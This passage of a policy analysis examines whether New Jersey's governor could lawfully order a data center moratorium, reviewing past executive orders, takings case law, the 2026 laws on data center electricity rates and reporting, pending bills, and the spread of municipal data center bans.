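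Furman (1982), writing for three appeals judges in *Orleans Builders & Developers v. Byrne*, again found the challenge to Order 71's validity moot, apart from the claim for compensation. The developer appealed again, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused in one line to review the case in *Orleans Builders & Developers v. Byrne* (1982).

So Order 71 shows what a governor once did, but it is weak evidence that the action was lawful. Furman did settle some questions that matter for data centers. The town's approval alone did not give Orleans a vested right to finish its project, because the state could apply stricter standards later. A data center with site plan approval but no air permit would be in a similar position.

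The judges also rejected the argument that a small project could do only tiny damage to a million-acre region. They reasoned that if every developer could make that argument, the combined effect would defeat the purpose of the law. A data center developer would surely make the same argument about the regional grid. But the judges were applying the Pinelands Protection Act by that point, so their reasoning would support a moratorium passed by the Legislature more directly than one ordered by Sherrill.

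### The other three precedents

| Governor and date | What the governor halted | Time limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne, February 1979 | State approvals for Pinelands development | 18 months, or until a law or federal approval of a plan | A state law, after less than five months |
| Kean, June 1987 | Development in freshwater wetlands | 18 months, or until a law | A state law, after about three weeks |
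| Florio, April 1990 | DEP approval of solid waste plans | Until the state acted on a task force's advice | A task force report that summer, which favored more recycling |
| Whitman, January 2000 | Some DEP approvals of wastewater plans | Until new planning rules | New DEP rules in 2008 |

Kean's Order 175 is the most encouraging of the three for the petitioners. He signed the Freshwater Wetlands Protection Act on July 1, 1987, just over three weeks after the order. The state had no general permit for building in freshwater wetlands at the time, so the order probably halted projects through the other state permits they needed. Jeff Tittel, an environmental campaigner, writes that the order came after years of inaction by the Legislature. Kean seems to have used it to force lawmakers to finish a bill.

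Jim Florio's Order 8 and Christie Whitman's Order 109 were narrower. As Food & Water Watch and its allies describe them, both governors told the DEP to withhold or limit its own approval of plans for garbage or sewage. A governor has fairly clear authority to do this, at least for a while. Whitman's order was an interim measure that depended on the DEP writing new rules, which took eight years, compared with the three years proposed for the data center moratorium.

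All four orders were about land, water or waste, which the state already regulated for environmental reasons. The DEP can refuse a permit for a project that would pollute a stream, but it has no obvious authority to refuse one because of higher electricity bills. An order based on water and air pollution would therefore follow the precedents more closely than one based on energy costs, even though energy costs are the first concern in the coalition's letter.

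*New Jersey’s history of moratoriums* (Tittel, 2026) counts at least 16 environmental moratoriums under 10 governors since 1960. The list mixes executive orders with laws, so the total is limited evidence of what a governor can order alone. For example, it includes the ban on single-use plastics, which the Legislature passed, and a halt on new nuclear plants that was based on a coastal development law. Sherrill needed a new law to lift that halt in April, according to *Gov. Sherrill Signs Law Lifting Moratorium on Nuclear Development* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026).

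In 1962 Governor Richard Hughes used an emergency order to stop building on sand dunes along the shore, but Tittel says a court struck it down. Tittel doesn't name the case or give the court's reasons, but lawyers for a data center company would want to find the ruling.

### Would the state have to pay developers?

The U.S. Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. Developers could claim that a moratorium had temporarily taken their land.

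The main federal case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that any ban on all use of their land, however temporary, was automatically a taking. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that courts should weigh the owner's financial loss and reasonable expectations, and the nature of the government's action. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but it did not find this 32-month one unreasonable.

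New Jersey's courts have been at least as favorable to governments. Furman said that a claim like Orleans's belonged in a trial court, but the principles he set out would make it hard to win. To be compensated, an owner must normally lose all or nearly all beneficial use of the whole property. The state has a stronger defense when it prevents harm, such as flooding or polluted water, than when it reserves land for a public benefit. In an earlier case, a landowner was entitled to compensation because Englewood had reserved the land for a year for a possible park. The state owes nothing for a halt during "a limited period of study and planning" that leads to a comprehensive system for an area.

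A three-year data center moratorium would be only four months longer than the Lake Tahoe one, and it would leave owners with more options, since they could usually still build a warehouse or sell the land. The best claims would probably come from companies with a half-built center that is useless for anything else, or with a signed contract to supply computing power by a fixed date. Sherrill could reduce this risk by exempting projects already under construction, but this would disappoint many of the people who signed the petition because of Vineland.

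The lack of a study would also be a problem. The judges excused moratoriums that allowed time for planning, so a court would want to see that someone was doing the planning. The petition doesn't name an agency to do it, so Sherrill would need to name one in her order.

### What an order could stop

| Approval | Who decides | What the governor could probably do by ordinary order |
|---|---|---|
| Air permits for generators | DEP | Pause decisions, if the reasons relate to pollution |
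| Flood hazard and wetlands permits | DEP | Pause decisions, subject to legal deadlines |
| Permits for large new wells | DEP | Pause decisions |
| Electricity connections | Utilities, mostly under BPU rules | Ask the BPU to act |
| Zoning and redevelopment plans | Town councils | Ask towns to wait |
| Site plans | Planning boards | Ask boards to wait |
| Building permits | Local officials, under a state code | Very little |

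Air permits would be the most effective place to start. Almost any data center's backup generators would be well above the state's 37-kilowatt permit threshold, and few investors would finish a data center without knowing whether they could run its generators. But the permit covers only the generators, so a confident developer could still put up the building and wait. A site that relied on batteries, or on fuel cells that qualified for an exemption, might avoid the pause altogether. The DEP would also have to check for generators running without permits, which it took months to notice in Vineland.

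Other DEP permits would cover fewer projects. A flood hazard permit applies in the Meadowlands but not on high ground inland. A permit for new wells applies only if the center pumps its own water, and DataOne plans to buy its water from the city.

The DEP can't simply leave every application undecided, because state law treats some, including those for flood hazard permits, as approved if the department doesn't rule on them within 90 days. Sherrill would have to either tell the DEP to reject such applications without prejudice, so that developers could reapply later, or use emergency powers to suspend the deadline. In Order 2, she interprets the Disaster Control Act as letting her waive statutes as well as rules, though she planned to use that power to speed up power plants.

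A pause based on electricity shortages would more naturally apply to grid connections. New Jersey has repeatedly banned new sewer connections in towns whose treatment plants were full. One of these bans had already blocked most of the 955 homes that Orleans still wanted to build before Byrne acted. A ban on connecting very large electricity customers until PJM has enough power plants would follow the same logic. But utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory, so the BPU would need to hold proceedings and find legal authority for an exception. The BPU also has little control over a city-owned utility like Vineland's, and the ban wouldn't affect a data center that made all its own power and needed no connection.

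The largest gap in the governor's power is over local approvals. Furman noted that Order 71 applied only to agencies under the governor's authority and did not restrict development under local permits. The Legislature had to extend the restrictions to towns and counties. It can also give a state agency permanent final authority over local decisions, as it did in the Pinelands. According to the New Jersey Courts, a town there must revoke its preliminary approval of a project if the Pinelands Commission disapproves. Without a similar law for the rest of the state, planning boards would have to keep deciding applications, many of which are approved automatically under state law if a board misses its deadline.

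Sherrill could order a pause on state permits now, but halting both "approval and construction," as the petition proposes, would require a statute or a very broad use of emergency power. An ordinary order would not stop builders who already have all their permits. The three requirements in the coalition's letter that are costliest for data centers (paying their own way, producing their own power and using renewable energy) would also require new laws or lengthy Board of Public Utilities proceedings.

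An order modeled on Byrne's would have the best chance. It would apply to state agencies, last no more than 18 months, end early if the Legislature acted, and allow exemptions for hardship and public need. A hospital that needed a new data center could apply for an exemption. Neither the petition nor the letter includes such an exemption.

### Would it survive a lawsuit?

Developers would probably sue within days, as the builders did in 1979. Sherrill's lawyers could reply that she was only supervising her own departments and that a temporary pause would prevent harm while the state planned. They could also cite an emergency in force since January and comparable orders by four governors from both parties. The coalition says these orders "provide precedent", but it cites no ruling that upheld any of them.

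Opponents could also argue that a blanket pause on permits is a new rule, which an agency can't adopt without public notice and comment. An appeals court rejected a similar argument in 1997. The DEP's commissioner had told staff to apply their policies consistently with the state's development plan, and the court held that this was an internal statement, according to the law firm Riker Danzig. That ruling would help Sherrill a little, but an order to stop approving any applications goes much further than an instruction on how to weigh them.

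The developers would have a good argument that Order 71 was different. Byrne was carrying out a federal law that covered a defined region, and the Secretary of the Interior had asked for his help. Congress has not asked New Jersey to plan for data centers. The developers could also cite the ruling against Christie's order, because the Legislature has already passed a law on what data centers pay for electricity and chose not to stop their construction. A judge might well conclude that Sherrill was replacing the Legislature's policy with her own.

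The governor has also publicly favored leaving the decision to towns, which would weaken her case for a moratorium. If she now ordered one under the January emergency, developers would ask what had changed. She would need a more recent reason, such as the shortfall in PJM's July auction, which was over 2,000 MW larger than the shortfall she cited in Order 2.

A temporary pause on DEP permits, with exemptions and an environmental justification, would probably have a better than even chance of surviving a court challenge. The petition's moratorium would have a much lower chance, because it would last twice as long as Byrne's or Kean's limit and would cover construction that needs no further state approval.

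The courts might never have to decide. Byrne avoided a ruling because lawmakers took over his moratorium while the builders' challenge was pending, and the case lasted less than five months. Sherrill could avoid one the same way only if the Legislature were willing to pass its own moratorium. In 1979, lawmakers had reasons to act because they had a federal law to carry out and the prospect of federal money to buy land.

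## What has New Jersey's state government done instead?

The Legislature has not passed a moratorium either. It passed five narrower laws on data centers and electricity costs, which Sherrill signed between July 7 and August 27, 2026. The laws should eventually make large data centers pay more of the cost of serving them, and the public will learn how much water and power each one uses. But none of them limits where a developer can build, how much water a center can take or how much noise it can make.

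### The plan of May 27

Sherrill announced her own data center plan two weeks after the date of the May letter. Nieto-Munoz (2026), in *Gov. Sherrill seeks limits on data center construction*, lists its four parts:

- data centers would contract with power generators and pay for the grid upgrades they need;
- they would report their energy and water use to the state every six months;
- the state would set a standard for community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises a town things like a recreation center or limits on noise;
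- data centers would hire local trade workers and pay prevailing wages, the standard local rates for construction work.

On August 27 the New Jersey Governor's Office announced that Governor Sherrill had delivered all four, which is a generous description. The first two led to laws, though the energy part changed in the process. For the third, the Department of Community Affairs sent towns nonbinding guidance on negotiating with developers. The guidance also outlines the state's labor standards, but Sherrill did not announce a new law on local hiring.

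The BPU, the DEP and the state's Economic Development Authority have also set up teams to advise towns. These teams could help a part-time planning board facing a developer's lawyers and engineers. They partly address the Alliance's complaint that municipal officials lack expertise, although the Alliance would rather have the state do the planning.

### Why Sherrill opposes a moratorium

Sherrill's spokesman, quoted by Hayes, argued that she had acted "instead of doing a three-year study on the issue". The Legislature moved quickly, passing the main electricity law about five weeks after she announced her plan, but the new rates may not apply until 2028. The reporting law starts with three years of data collection, after which the BPU will decide whether to make it permanent, so the state is doing something like a three-year study anyway. Sherrill's approach lets developers build during that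 time, while the petition would make them wait for the results.

In September Sherrill argued for local choice. She told Kahn that a developer might offer to invest in a town's schools or build a community center, and that the town could decide whether the offer was good enough. This makes sense for noise or property taxes, which mostly affect the host town, but less sense for an aquifer or electric grid that other towns share. Sherrill said in the same interview that Virginia had frustrated her by "sucking all the power out of PJM". A New Jersey town that accepts a very large data center also draws power away from its neighbors, though on a smaller scale.

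Sherrill also wants some of the industry's business. In the statement reported in *Sherrill unveils statewide plan to regulate data centers in New Jersey* (Knapp, 2026), she said her rules would let communities benefit from AI innovation and help shape it. A moratorium would make that harder, at least for three years.

### The July law on electricity rates

The most important of the five laws is A796, known in the Senate as S731. The Senate passed it on June 30 and Sherrill approved it on July 7, according to *A 796* (2026) on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Its sponsor, Assemblyman David Bailey Jr., compared it to a prenuptial agreement. He wants data centers to come to New Jersey, but to commit to paying first.

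The final text, New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), tells the BPU to write standards for serving large data centers. Each utility must then propose special rates that follow the standards. The main requirements are:

- a large data center pays the costs its utility incurs to serve it;
- it guarantees payment for at least 85% of the electricity it requests, normally for ten years, and provides a deposit or other security;
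- it commits to some form of flexibility, such as using less power when the grid is strained;
- in an emergency, the utility cuts power to large data centers before homes;
- a developer discloses any similar request it has made to another utility, in New Jersey or elsewhere.

The guarantee protects other customers if a data center closes or never grows as planned. Suppose a company asks for 100 MW, and the utility builds a substation for it. If demand for AI computing falls and the center uses only 30 MW, the company still has to pay for 85 MW. Under ordinary rates, other customers could pay for much of the unused equipment.

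Shared equipment will be harder. The Legislature assigns data centers the cost of infrastructure built "solely or primarily" for them in one clause, and in another protects other customers from costs resulting "entirely or nearly entirely" from data centers. A substation that uses 70% of its capacity to serve a data center and the rest to serve a neighborhood would meet the first description but probably not the second. The BPU will have to decide who pays for it, and a lot of money could depend on that decision.

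The BPU has until July 7, 2027, to issue its standards. Utilities then have 180 days to file their proposals, which the BPU has to review "expeditiously" but with no fixed deadline. If everyone uses the time allowed, the new rates will start in 2028. They will normally apply to any application for a large new connection that is still pending when they take effect, so a developer can't avoid them just by applying early.

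If a utility approved a data center for service before July 7, 2026, the center doesn't have to provide the ten-year guarantee or the deposit for the approved amount of power, but it still has to meet the flexibility rules. The law applies only to electric public utilities, which probably leaves out city-owned ones like Vineland's.

### Is the threshold 50 or 100 megawatts?

The Board of Public Utilities will choose a threshold for each utility, and the Legislature has required only that it be no higher than 50 MW.

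The 100 MW figure comes from the version the Assembly passed in March, which WHYY's *N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay* describes. The Senate replaced that text on May 28, the day after Sherrill announced her plan. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), a research group at Rutgers, says the law creates a rate class for centers using at least 50 MW. But 50 MW is the highest threshold the BPU can set, and it could choose a lower one, such as the 20 MW in the May letter.

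The BPU must also count data centers together if they have a common owner, sit on the same or adjoining land, or share important infrastructure. This closes the gap that the coalition's request leaves for split projects.

The rule on common ownership could affect companies that own several mid-sized data centers. NJBIA, the state's main business association, opposed an early draft because it would have counted a company with ten separate facilities of 8 to 10 MW as one large customer. It became neutral after lawmakers removed that provision. The final wording seems to bring the provision back, since common ownership alone is enough for facilities to be counted together. The BPU may read the wording more narrowly, but these companies have a reason to follow its proceedings.

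### Does the law require clean power?

The Legislature told the Board of Public Utilities to "incentivize" large data centers to bring their own new clean generation or energy storage. A center that makes a binding commitment to do so gets priority for its grid connection, which could be valuable to a company in a hurry. The law doesn't require this commitment, although several of its supporters think it does, so a company can decline and wait.

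In July, the New Jersey Governor's Office correctly described the law's clean energy provision as an incentive. By August it was saying that the law "requires data centers to bring their own clean energy". The environmental group NRDC makes the same mistake in *New Jersey Passes Trailblazing Data Center Legislation*, as does New Jersey Policy Perspective, a left-leaning think tank, in *New Jersey Will Hold Data Centers Accountable for Cost Increases* (2026). Evergreen Action, a climate campaign group that also supports the law, refers to "incentives".

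The difference affects household bills as well as emissions. Brian Lipman, who represents ratepayers before the BPU, told lawmakers that the March version would cover the cost of delivering electricity but not increases in the price of the electricity itself. Requiring data centers to bring new generation would help with those increases, but Lipman warned that if only New Jersey did this, developers would "just go across the river to Pennsylvania".

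The final version does a little more about supply. A large data center can pay other customers to use less electricity at peak times and receive credit for the reduction. It must also pay its share of what PJM charges its utility for the special purchase of new power plants, if that purchase goes ahead. Neither provision protects households from the regional capacity price.

### Two July laws on utility costs

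Sherrill signed two other electricity laws on July 7. They apply whether or not anyone builds a data center, and they may do more to hold down bills in the next few years.

A2757 removes a bonus for utility shareholders. Federal regulators let a utility earn an extra half percentage point on its shareholders' investment in transmission if it voluntarily belongs to a regional grid organization like PJM. New Jersey's utilities have belonged to PJM for years, but the law makes membership compulsory, so they no longer qualify. On $1 billion of shareholders' investment, that would save customers about $5 million a year.

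A5188 covers "supplemental" transmission projects, which are lines and substations that utilities plan themselves rather than ones PJM orders to keep the regional grid reliable. Utilities used to be able to build many of these without state approval and pass the cost on to customers. They now need a certificate from the state, which has 180 days to decide, or 120 if the project uses advanced equipment that improves the grid's performance.

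These projects cost New Jersey customers $14.7 billion between 2008 and 2025, or 79% of their transmission expenses. The governor's office says New Jersey accounts for 12% of PJM's demand but nearly 22% of its supplemental spending. If the state's share of spending had matched its share of demand, its customers would have paid roughly $6.7 billion less. Some of the difference may have paid for necessary repairs to an old, crowded grid, but it is hard to know how much because nobody had to justify the projects.

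Sherrill says her administration's actions in its first six months, including all three July laws, will save customers more than $1 billion a year. The estimate comes from Synapse Energy Economics, a consulting firm. Divided among 3.6 million residential customers, $1 billion would be about $23 a month each, or less if businesses receive part of it. The total includes measures unrelated to data centers, so it doesn't show how much the new data center rates will save.

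### The August reporting law

On August 27 Sherrill signed S3379, which requires data centers to report their energy and water use to the BPU every six months. *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (McKillop and McGowan, 2026) explains that the law applies to data centers of any size. It excludes facilities that hospitals and other health care providers use mainly for their own operations.

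Data centers that had been open for at least a year had to file their reports by November 27, and newer ones have until late February 2027. The BPU must publish each report within 30 days, so the first figures should be available by the end of December.

An operator must report its total energy use, the energy used by its computers, its water sources, and its total and peak daily water use. The peak figure is a useful addition to the bill that Senator M. Teresa Ruiz introduced in February, which required only the total for water.

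Operators must also list their on-site power supplies and provide permit information for them. If this rule had existed a year earlier, DataOne would have had to either disclose its Vineland generators or leave them out of an official report, and the DEP might have noticed them sooner.

Data centers that receive state incentives must submit extra efficiency measures, but the BPU has to keep these confidential unless it can combine figures from at least five facilities. This seems backwards, because the public has a stronger claim to information about companies it subsidizes. The secrecy may not matter much in practice, because the public report includes both numbers needed to calculate power usage effectiveness. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026), as introduced in February, defines this as a center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A center that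 uses 130 million kilowatt-hours, including 100 million for its computers, has a ratio of 1.3.

The law is weaker than what its sponsor first wanted. An earlier bill required quarterly reports, and Governor Murphy returned it to the Legislature in October 2025, according to the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Senate Bill No. 4293* (2025). The law firm Pashman Stein Walder Hayden says Ruiz then wrote a scaled-back version to meet Murphy's concerns and reintroduced it this year after it died in committee.

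### Is reporting a form of regulation?

The Alliance and its allies wanted much more. Rhoads called reporting after the damage is done "the antithesis of guardrails" (Knapp, 2026, *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more*). Ben Dziobek of Climate Revolution Action Network objected that operators submit their own figures with no independent audit, and that the bill sets no limits on use and no penalties for polluting or driving up prices. Food & Water Watch reported that dozens of protesters called for a statewide moratorium outside the South Brunswick library where Sherrill signed the bill.

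Tittel (2026) made the same case at more length in *Governor Sherrill’s data center bills aren’t guardrails. They’re green lights*. He wrote that "transparency is not regulation" and compared the law to counting calories while eating everything in sight. He pointed out that the state still has no siting standards for data centers and no caps on their water or energy use.

The critics are right that a company can comply fully with S3379 and still drain a stream. But under the law, the state will collect much of the information that the petition asks it to gather during a moratorium, without having to impose one.

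A better objection is that the early reports may not cover the most relevant data centers. Most existing centers are fairly small, so their water use is a poor guide to that of a 300 MW center with a different cooling system. The most informative reports will probably come from the first few very large centers, after developers have built them.

Other environmental groups supported the law. In the Sierra Club's *Governor Sherrill Signs Energy & Water Reporting Bill* (2026), state director Anjuli Ramos-Busot called the law a step in the right direction. Allison McLeod of the New Jersey League of Conservation Voters said, "You can't manage what you don't measure." The Sierra Club did not sign the May letter, but it now wants a siting law to protect farmland and open space, with strict safeguards on heat and noise, so its aims overlap with the Alliance's.

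Tittel, who used to run the state's Sierra Club, was unhappy that leaders of some environmental groups attended the signing. He thought their presence made it look as though environmentalists supported Sherrill's policies in general.

### How much did the state save on tax credits?

On the same day, Sherrill signed a law ending tax credits for AI data centers. Kahn and *Sherrill’s weak data center reporting is barely better than Murphy’s subsidy* (atomtabloid, 2026) both describe it as ending a $500 million program. The state had already awarded half of that, $250 million, to CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, for a data center in Kenilworth. WRNJ Radio's *Assembly approves bill to eliminate $250 million* reports that the bill, A5165, eliminated the unclaimed $250 million and did not affect existing awards.

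The Assembly voted 74 to 4 to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits (Seewald, 2026, *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits*). In May, Blackburn (2026) reported in *N.J. legislators to introduce bill cutting tax incentives for data centers* that the bill's sponsors said the savings would fund ratepayer relief, solar power and energy storage. By late June, the plan was to redirect the unspent credits to the Economic Development Authority (Seewald, 2026, *Bill redirects unspent AI data center tax credits to EDA*), so households are unlikely to receive a $250 million rebate.

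Tittel also wants the state to take back CoreWeave's award. The Kenilworth center should create 143 permanent jobs, at about $1.75 million in credits per job. Chen (2026), in *Cutting Off Data Center Subsidies Is the Right Move for New Jersey*, supported the repeal but considered the first $250 million already lost. By Tittel's account, the state will pay over five years starting in 2027, and only if CoreWeave meets its requirements, so the money isn't entirely lost yet. But canceling an award that the company has relied on would probably lead to a lawsuit and could make other businesses wary of the state's promises.

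### The coalition's seven conditions

In the May letter, published by Food & Water Watch (2026), the coalition lists seven conditions that laws or regulations must meet before a moratorium ends. The state has not fully met any of them.

| Condition | Status in December 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New and existing data centers pay their own way and produce their own power | Partly met | The July law assigns them more costs, but the new rates have not started and self-supply is optional |
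| Data centers do not degrade water supplies or harm the environment | Unmet | No new limits |
| Data centers use renewable energy | Unmet | Incentives only |
| Forecasts leave out duplicate or questionable projects | Partly met | Developers must disclose similar requests, but PJM controls the forecast |
| The public gets notice and hearings before approval of a data center permit | Unmet | No new requirement |
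| Data centers face regular reporting and audits of energy and water use | Partly met | Reports every six months, but no audits |
| The state does not subsidize data centers | Partly met | Unclaimed credits are gone, but CoreWeave's award remains and there is no general ban |

Some of these scores are debatable. Planning boards already hold hearings on site plans, so the fifth condition could count as partly met. I scored it as unmet because the coalition asked for something new, and the Legislature has not changed the notice rules that the Alliance blames for what happened in Vineland.

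The state has made progress on financial issues and information but almost none on the environment or public participation. This is roughly what you would expect from a governor who campaigned on electricity bills. The Alliance, whose petition doesn't mention household bills, has gotten much less of what it wanted.

The table also gives a rough idea of how long the coalition's moratorium would last. If Sherrill had ordered one in May 2026, the first condition alone could have kept it in force until 2028, when the new rates should start. Rules on water and renewable energy would probably have taken longer, since lawmakers have yet to pass any. The coalition's moratorium has no fixed term, but it could easily have lasted the three years that the petition seeks.

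### Bills still before the Legislature

Lawmakers have announced more than a dozen other data center bills. The session runs through 2027, so the bills don't expire this month, but the important ones have made little progress.

The bill closest to what the petitioners want, A5482, would pause data centers above 10 MW for six months. An Assembly member introduced it in mid-September, and there seem to be no reports of a vote since. The May letter set the threshold at 20 MW, so the bill would stop more projects, but for a much shorter time. If the pause began in January 2027, it would end in July, around the BPU's deadline for its rate standards and before any utility had new rates. Sherrill would have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override her veto.

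S680 would require new AI data centers to get all their electricity from new renewable sources, new nuclear plants or both, and to have an energy plan reviewed by the BPU before going ahead. The bill had passed the Senate's environment committee and was before its budget committee in April, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Legislature Advances Five Data Center Regulation Bills* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have advanced since. New nuclear plants take many years to build, and a 300 MW center would need a very large amount of solar or wind power, plus storage, so the requirement might work much like a moratorium for the biggest projects. Lipman's warning about Pennsylvania applies to this bill too.

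The broadest proposal is S4402, Senator Troy Singleton's *Responsible Data Center Development and Resource Protection Act* (New Jersey Legislature, 2026). It would require the developer of a center of 25 MW or more to submit an impact statement to the State Planning Commission before applying to a town. The statement would cover 19 subjects, including peak water use, noise and the combined effects of several projects. A planning board could not approve the center until the commission had approved the statement.

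This would prevent a repeat of Vineland's late impact statement. The DEP could also refuse to let a large center take more than 100,000 gallons of water a day if that would put too much stress on an aquifer. DataOne's estimated average use in Vineland is below that level, but a center like it would still have to submit a water assessment.

The bill has weaknesses. The commission would have 60 days to review each statement in consultation with three other agencies, and approval would be automatic if it missed the deadline. The bill also doesn't set out clear grounds for rejecting a statement, leaving most of the details to later regulations. The commission would give priority to projects in redevelopment areas, the kind of designation that the Alliance says let Vineland's developers avoid scrutiny.

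S4402 has been in a Senate committee since June 4. FastDemocracy's *Responsible Data Center Development and Resource Protection Act* (2026) shows that its Assembly version, A5294, went to committee on June 18 and lists no later action. If lawmakers passed the bill with firmer deadlines and standards, it would do more for water and siting than all five of this year's laws.

A smaller bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 5224* (2026), would make developers disclose certain information to residents and officials before a planning board considers a site plan. It went to an Assembly committee in June. Residents would learn more about a project than they do now, but often still too late to influence the council's decision to permit data centers on the site.

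## Why have towns passed their own bans, and will the bans hold?

About 120 of New Jersey's 564 municipalities have passed their own restrictions on data centers while the moratorium bill is pending in the Legislature. Most of these are outright bans, and most will probably hold because towns have wide power over land use and few developers would sue a town where they never planned to build. The bans at risk are in a few towns that first welcomed a data center and then changed their minds. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a New Jersey ban is valid.

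### Counting the bans

Pemberton Township in Burlington County passed the first ban on February 20, 2026, according to the Pinelands Alliance. 710 WOR's *Why Are More New Jersey Towns Pulling The Plug* (2026) reported 12 bans by June 25, and *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) reported more than 25 by August 5.

The counts diverge after that. Insider NJ's August 25 press release, *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers* (2026), puts the number of towns with bans at 38. Tittel counted at least 39 bans or restrictions on August 30, and Hayes reported 93 three days later.

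The higher figure includes older bans, so it doesn't mean that towns passed 54 in three days. Ben Dziobek of Climate Revolution Action Network told Hayes that his coalition had a hand in nearly 40 bans, and that he then did some research and found far more. The lower figures probably count only the bans campaigners already knew about, while the higher one adds towns that had acted without them.

The Pinelands Alliance gives a total of 110 municipalities as of October 20, but its list has only 105 names, and one of those is Mercer County. The list runs alphabetically by county and stops at Salem, so it has no towns from Somerset, Sussex, Union or Warren counties. At least three towns in those counties have bans: Montgomery and Warren townships in Somerset, and Andover in Sussex. The list may be missing its end, in which case 110 could be the right number of entries.

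The count depends more on what the Alliance treats as a ban. ANJEC says six of the towns on the list, including Newark, have passed or proposed moratoriums. It records Little Egg Harbor's ordinance as introduced but not passed, and says Hammonton's existing zoning doesn't permit data centers. Removing those eight towns and Mercer County, and adding the three missing towns, leaves 99. So roughly 100 towns, or 18% of the state's municipalities, had their own bans in late October.

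ANJEC's own total is the highest, at 122 "bans or restrictions" on October 28, with another 13 introduced. *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible'* (Hayes, 2026) reported more than 120 on December 2, but it links to ANJEC's page, so this is probably the October count.

### How a ban works

The Alliance and Dziobek's group drafted ordinance language and shared it with dozens of local officials. The Alliance says its model ordinance explicitly prohibits data centers as a permitted use. Towns adopt it as an amendment to their zoning codes, which usually applies to every district.

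Many zoning codes already forbid any use they don't list, so a data center ban may only make an existing prohibition explicit. Mannington Township's *ORD 26-01* (2026), adopted in March, amends the code "to confirm" that data centers are prohibited. An explicit ban is still useful because developers can no longer argue that a data center is a kind of warehouse or light industry.

The council introduces the ordinance, the planning board checks it against the town's master plan, and the council holds a public hearing before the final vote. In Andover, the land use board found the ban consistent with the master plan on May 19, and the township committee adopted it nine days later, on May 28, according to the Township Journal.

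Even after a town bans data centers, state law lets a landowner ask the zoning board for a use variance, which requires special reasons and at least five votes in favor. A use variance is much harder to get than site plan approval for a permitted use, though Vineland's board granted several for the site that later became the data center. Existing data centers can stay open after a ban, but expanding one would normally require a variance.

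Towns have to decide what to prohibit, which is difficult because most offices and hospitals have a server room. Hamilton Township in Atlantic County postponed a vote after its planning board objected to the wording, according to WOND's *Hamilton Township Data Centers*. Collingswood also banned "computing nodes". A company installs these small units at a home or business, pays or credits the owner, and sells the computing power to others.

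### Why the bans spread

Dziobek calls the process a feedback loop, in which one town passes a ban and a neighbor copies the exact text. Middletown introduced a ban in September, shortly after neighboring Holmdel adopted one, according to Public Record NJ's *Middletown Township Introduces Ordinance to Ban Data Centers* (2026). In Salem County, 12 of the 15 municipalities are on the Alliance's list. One of the other three is Lower Alloways Creek, which has New Jersey's nuclear plants and may be the county's most attractive town for data center developers.

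Residents have pushed for bans because of electricity bills, water and noise, and a council gives up very little by passing one if no developer is interested. Asbury Park's mayor told Hayes that opposing data centers was "easy" because his 1.4-square-mile city has nowhere to put one. A Jackson councilman who introduced that town's ban said nobody was looking to build there, but he wanted to be forward-thinking. The number of bans is good evidence of how unpopular data centers are, but the bans have closed less suitable land to developers than that number suggests.

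Andover's decision was more expensive. Mayor Tom Walsh said that a data center there could have brought in $5 million a year for 30 years in payments in place of property taxes. He gave up the project after residents berated the committee at meetings. He told Hayes that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness."

### Why towns ban instead of pausing

The petition asks the state to halt data center applications while it studies them, but New Jersey's Municipal Land Use Law mostly forbids an undecided town from doing the same, even for a year. Section 40:55D-90 bars towns from stopping development while they prepare a master plan or new zoning. A town can impose a moratorium only if a qualified health professional states in writing that there is a clear and imminent danger to residents' health, and for no more than six months.

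This helps explain why there are so many bans and so few moratoriums. It also creates a difficulty for more cautious towns such as Hamilton Township, which passed a temporary ban while officials investigate. Its mayor wants a permanent ordinance in place by the end of the year that will withstand legal challenges. But the temporary ban may be easier to challenge than a permanent one, unless the township has the health opinion that the law requires.

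ANJEC links to a model moratorium alongside the model bans, so other towns may take the same risk. It also reports one-year moratoriums in Mercer and Warren counties. The county moratoriums probably stop very little private construction, because New Jersey counties don't control zoning.

The restriction applies to municipalities, not to the Legislature. The petitioners could therefore argue that if a temporary pause is the right policy, the state has to adopt it, because towns generally can't. This is a decent argument, but the petition doesn't include it.

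### The Monroe Township lawsuit

The most closely watched case is in Monroe Township, Gloucester County. Hexa Builders, a Princeton developer, has wanted to build at 3043 Black Horse Pike since 2022. The township adopted a redevelopment plan for warehouses there in February 2023 and added data centers as a permitted use on March 12, 2025.

McKillop (2026), in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*, gives the fullest account of what followed:

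| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hexa applies to build two warehouses totaling about 1.6 million square feet |
| January 8, 2026 | The planning board approves the warehouses, despite objections to a possible data center |
| Late January | The council asks the board to draft standards for data centers, covering noise, water use and emissions, among other things |
| March 11 | The council drops the draft standards from its agenda |
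| April 8 | The council introduces a township-wide ban, and Hexa applies to turn one warehouse into a data center |
| April 22 | The council adopts the ban and repeals the 2025 change |
| May 12 | The planning board rules Hexa's new application incomplete |
| May 13 | Both ordinances take effect |
| June 5 | Hexa sues |

The January approval was for warehouses, although Hayes described it in December as preliminary approval of a data center. Janoski (2026) reports in *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds* that Hexa planned to convert the larger warehouse eventually. Even so, the difference weakens Hexa's case, because an approval for one use doesn't normally carry over to another.

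Hexa makes 20 claims and seeks more than $300 million. It argues that the ban violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because Monroe permits warehouses that are similar to data centers. A court would normally ask only whether the township had a rational reason for treating them differently, and a data center's power and cooling needs are an obvious one.

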